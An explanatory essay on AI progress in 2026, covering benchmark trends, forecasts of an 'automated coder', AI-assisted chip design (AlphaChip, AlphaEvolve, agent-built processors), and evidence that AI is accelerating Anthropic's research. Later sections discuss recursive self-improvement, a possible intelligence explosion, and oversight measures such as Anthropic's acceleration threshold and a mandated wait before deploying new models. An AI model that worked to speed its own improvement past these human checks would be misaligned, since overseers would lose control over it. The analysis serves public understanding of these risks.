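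In November 2026 METR tried to extend its measurements by testing public models on skills that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

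Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The OpenAI data cover only four months at one company, but they are evidence about actual research, unlike METR's automatically scored tasks.

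### A capability index and Moore's law

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the best model at 161 in mid-2026, with the index rising 15 points a year.

The index has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, after slower growth before that. This is consistent with exponential growth in compute, because in the AI Futures Project's model each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, 15 points correspond to roughly a tenfold increase. The slope may differ between companies. METR found that on Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before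 (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Like Moore's law, these trends show steady growth on a suitable scale, and a forecaster can extend them without knowing the cause. But the evidence for them is weaker. METR's record covers about 11 doublings in six years at its long-run rate, while the price of computing has halved about 37 times since the 1940s. A transistor count also means the same thing in every decade, whereas evaluators have to replace their tests whenever models master them.

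Neither trend is measured per dollar, as price-performance is, and a developer can lengthen a model's time horizon by spending more on each attempt. A trend in time horizons therefore can't show when AI will do a task more cheaply than a person.

Nobody has a theory of AI progress as good as Dennard scaling, which let engineers calculate the gains from a smaller transistor. Training compute is the obvious candidate for what drives that progress, but it has grown recently mostly because budgets rose about 3.5-fold a year. Research effort on chips grew only 7 percent a year, a pace an industry can sustain for decades. If AI progress depends on spending, it could slow within a few years even if the price of computing keeps falling at the same rate.

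### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. An update that summer moved the group's dates slightly earlier.

That update relies less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. AI Futures Project now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. In the simplest version of this method, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate until the uplift reaches 20. Kokotajlo assumes an uplift of 2 today and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift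 reaches 20 in spring 2028. The table shows how the forecast depends on today's uplift, for which the evidence conflicts.

| Uplift today | Basis | Wait for an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR thinks is biased downward | 44 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its own staff | 13 months |

The group also extrapolated time horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. In giving these dates, they also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without government limits.

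*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The median expert puts the chance of broad agreement before 2100 that AGI exists at 80 percent, so the implied chance by 2050 is about 40 percent. For the less demanding milestone of an automated coder, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a 60 percent chance by January 2030. Both forecasts can be right, because an AI that writes all of a company's software might still be unable to do a lawyer's or a manager's job.

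Both groups have short records, and they have erred in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario. The institute's superforecasters predicted in 2022 that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but according to Hadshar, developers had already passed that figure by 2023.

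## 2020 to 2026: AI systems that help design chips and AI

AI systems now help design the chips they run on, and they write much of the code that trains their successors. This is the most direct case so far of a technology helping to improve itself. AI companies publish figures on this, but most of these figures measure how much their staff use AI. It is harder to find out how much faster the technology improves as a result.

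### Arranging the blocks of a chip

A processor contains large ready-made blocks called macros, many of them memory, surrounded by millions of small logic gates. Their positions determine the length of the wires, which affects how fast the chip runs and how much energy it uses. Programs had placed macros by rules of thumb for decades, but engineers still spent weeks adjusting them by hand. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a team at Google proposed that a neural network could learn to place macros through repeated attempts.

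In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to choose high-scoring actions more often. Google's program, later named AlphaChip, divides the chip's surface into a grid and places one macro at a time, as *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) explains. Another program then fills in the small gates, and the score depends on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. A layout with 100 macros therefore gives the network only one score for 100 decisions, so it needs many layouts to learn which decisions were good. To address this, Google trained the network on other chips first.

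The team claimed that its method outperformed the best existing programs and that its layouts for Google's AI accelerators matched or beat those of human experts. In the version that *Nature* published in 2021, the team reported that the method did in under six hours work that took engineers months.

Other chip designers doubted the comparison. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's program against a stronger version of simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but early on it also accepts some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck. The stronger version runs several searches at once and replaces the worst with copies of the best. Cheng and colleagues also ran the finished layouts through a commercial design program to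 calculate speed, power and area after wiring, instead of relying on the rough score that the network trains on. In their first tests, annealing and a commercial placement program usually did at least as well as Google's method.

The original results were also hard to reproduce because Google had used its own confidential chip designs and the code it released left out parts of the method. Google replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not trained the network on other chips first, had given it far less computing power, and had stopped its training too early. Cheng and colleagues have since tested a newer release with and without earlier training. They still list the claims about the method's performance on larger designs and its training on other chips as unconfirmed.

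Google has kept using AlphaChip, which is good evidence that its engineers find it useful, but not that it beats other methods given the same computing power. The gains Google reports are modest. For 25 blocks of its sixth-generation TPU, Google says AlphaChip's layouts had 6.2 percent less wire than its engineers' layouts. Even if all of a chip's energy went into its wires, that would raise energy efficiency by 6.6 percent, which is about two months of progress if efficiency doubles every two years.

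### From single circuits to whole processors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on code instead of layouts. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google planned to use the simplified circuit in an upcoming TPU. Google did not report how much the simplification improved the chip as a whole.

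The gains in training code are easier to measure. AlphaEvolve made a key program for Google's Gemini models run 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini, so an AI model sped up the training of its successors. But a 23 percent speed-up cuts a program's running time by 19 percent, so the program must have accounted for only about 5 percent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save. If each new model cut training time by another 1 percent, halving it would take 69 models.

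By 2026 researchers were using AI agents, which can run design programs and correct their own work, to design whole processors. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that started from a 219-word list of requirements. In 12 hours, without human help, it produced several versions of a working design, including the tests and the final layout. The processor would run at 1.48 gigahertz and perform about as well as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

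The processor is only 70 micrometres on each side, so an 800-square-millimetre chip, about the size of an H100, would have room for 160,000 copies. The layout uses a research kit that imitates a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, so it has not had to meet a real factory's requirements. *Design Conductor* shows that an agent can do every step of a simple design, but not that agents can improve on the best commercial chips, where the difficulty is making billions of transistors work together.

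Later projects are closer to that problem. According to *CHIA* (2026), the same company reported in May that a second version had taken 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models. *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) is about improving a processor core, again autonomously. The core carries out instructions as soon as their data are ready instead of in their original order. People still make important decisions in some of this work. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested the circuits, but a person set the goals, suggested major changes, approved the work and decided when to stop.

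### Three loops and their delays

Better chip designs are only one way for AI to speed up its own progress. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

| Loop | What AI would improve | Slowest part | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training methods | Experiments and training a new model | Weeks to months |
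| Chip technology | The design of chips | Making new chips and installing them | One to a few years |
| Chip production | The number of chips made | Building factories | Several years |

Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first and chip production last, so the software loop could complete several cycles before the others complete one.

The steps in each loop happen in sequence, so speeding up one step can't make the loop shorter than the other steps combined. Suppose that a new AI chip takes 12 months to design, four to manufacture and test, and eight to reach data centres in large numbers. If an agent did the design in 12 hours, the loop would still take a year. New chips also add to an existing stock, so a company's total computing power improves less than the chips do. If a company's yearly purchases normally add 40 percent to its computing power, chips with twice the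 computing power for the same money would add 80 percent. After a year of deliveries, its total would be 1.8 times the starting level instead of 1.4, which is 29 percent higher.

The software loop avoids these delays because a better algorithm runs on existing chips. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. If each new idea needs a larger experiment than the last, researchers will also have to wait for hardware. Forethought points out that even if the software loop is too weak to make AI progress explosive by itself, it might still do so in combination with improvements in chip technology.

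### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automated AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic's Research and Development (R&D) Automation Index uses. At level 0, people do the work without AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI does the work without people. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

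To make the index, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did the work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Claude may make systematic mistakes when judging its own company's use of models, but the error would have to be very large to explain a rise from 1 to 26 percent.

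A bigger problem is that the index doesn't measure speed. Suppose research tasks are done one after another and all used to take equally long. If Claude now did its 26 percent of them instantly, research would go 1.35 times as fast, before counting any help with the other tasks. If Claude took as long as a person, the index would be the same, but research would be no faster.

Anthropic also tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the speed-up rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold in less than a year. This is a large gain in one kind of programming skill, but full-scale training is unlikely to speed up as much, because engineers have already spent years removing waste from that code. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent gain is a better guide to how much improvement is still possible there, at least for one program.

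OpenAI's staff have increased their use of AI just as quickly. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows that the median OpenAI researcher used almost no paid AI computing in February but about $600 worth a day by late August, which comes to about $150,000 over a working year.

People at Anthropic now have trouble keeping up with their AI agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports a company study in which agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code had become the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it.

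### How research can stay equally fast

Suppose a laboratory has 50 researchers, who can each prepare two experiments a month, and enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. One experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, so the laboratory makes five improvements a month. It then brings in agents that do 80 percent of the preparation, so each researcher can prepare ten experiments a month. Together the researchers can now prepare 500, but the chips can still run only 100, so the laboratory still makes five improvements a month.

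The researchers and the company could truthfully report that the researchers had become five times as productive at preparing experiments and that AI did 80 percent of that work. But to speed up progress, AI would have to help the laboratory get more out of its chips. For example, if agents picked the most promising 100 of the 500 ideas and one in ten of those worked, the laboratory would make ten improvements a month. Testing each idea with half the computing power would have the same effect.

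AI laboratories use most of their research computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing for experiments in 2024 and only 10 percent for the final training of models. This doesn't prove that chips are the bottleneck, because a laboratory may run many experiments because they are useful and still be able to replace some of them with more thought. A study of how well labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

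### Has progress sped up?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez), Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

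METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), adds that the models of July 2026 may plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

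METR's estimate depends on which models it includes and how it analyses the data. Its central figure was 1.9, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes three unreleased models.

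Earlier in the year, faster growth in training compute was a serious alternative explanation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it might account for the strength of Claude Mythos. METR is confident that compute growth does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed. If the company's progress has doubled, it would be 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

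In the AI Futures Project's model, the index rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute. At the industry-wide rates from Astral Codex Ten, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, including a factor of 3 from better algorithms. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 114-fold a year. If actual compute grew no faster than before, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 32. Either Anthropic's algorithms are improving extraordinarily fast, or the index exaggerates the acceleration. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

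Outsiders can't judge this for themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already complained in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

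In Ramez Naam's data from OpenAI, by contrast, the length of task that AI could complete grew only slowly, even as its use rose fast. His data and METR's come from different companies and measure different things. Models may be improving rapidly on well-specified tests but much less on the varied work that researchers give them. If so, METR's doubling is real but overstates how much closer AI has come to replacing researchers.

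### Is the feedback strong enough?

Faster progress isn't necessarily self-sustaining, since companies have also been adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if these stopped growing. They avoid the usual term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for everything from slight feedback to AI that develops its successors entirely by itself. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

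(return to research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been growing about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. At that return, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last. Bloom and colleagues' figures for transistors give a return of 5, so AI software has needed much faster growth in research effort than transistors did for the same rate of improvement.

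The third quantity is the best measured. A doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. The condition is then

1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1,

where *e* is the proportional gain in research productivity from each additional point. It must be at least 1/6.5, or 15 percent. From the productivity gains that engineers report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

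If each point makes research 9 percent more productive, 4.5 points make it about 1.5 times as productive. The next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work, so with the same staff and chips it takes about 1.33 times as long (2/1.5). If the first doubling took 8 months, the next three would take about 11, 14 and 19 months, so progress would slow down even though AI was making research much more productive.

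Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions, in each case with no further growth in staff or chips.

| Assumption | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Gain in research productivity per doubling | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 133% |
| Research effort has grown fivefold a year | 2.8 times | 1.5 times | 184% |
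| Each point adds 18% to research productivity | 2.0 times | 2.3 times | 89% |
| Efficiency has grown tenfold a year | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 93% |
| The same, with fewer index points per doubling | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 109% |

Some evidence supports each of these assumptions. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so total research effort may be growing faster than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues find signs that the gain per point is rising. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when one counts every stage of development. But combined with training compute that grows four- to fivefold a year, that estimate implies that the index should rise about 25 points a year, and it actually rises about 15. The last row uses fewer points per doubling to match the actual rise, and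 the acceleration disappears.

The result also assumes that the three quantities stay constant. If agents improve only some parts of the training process, the other parts will eventually limit progress, and the acceleration will be temporary. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

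METR's later finding is consistent with this analysis. Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if staff and chips were fixed, but Anthropic has kept adding both. AI could have doubled the company's rate of progress even if it couldn't sustain that rate without more staff and chips. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

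### The case for a rapid acceleration

Others expect the feedback to become strong enough soon. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its twofold threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

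The surprise is a good reason to take shorter forecasts more seriously, but the absence of visible bottlenecks is weaker evidence for them. METR looked only 12 months ahead, changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during its investigation, and says it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also removed much of METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a 30 November essay in which Dario Amodei writes that AI can't yet build its successor without people, but may be able to soon. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

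A fixed wait would slow the fastest loop the most. If developing a new model takes nine months, adding 90 days lengthens the cycle by a third. If AI ever reduced development to two weeks, the same wait would make the cycle more than seven times as long, allowing about three and a half generations a year instead of 26.
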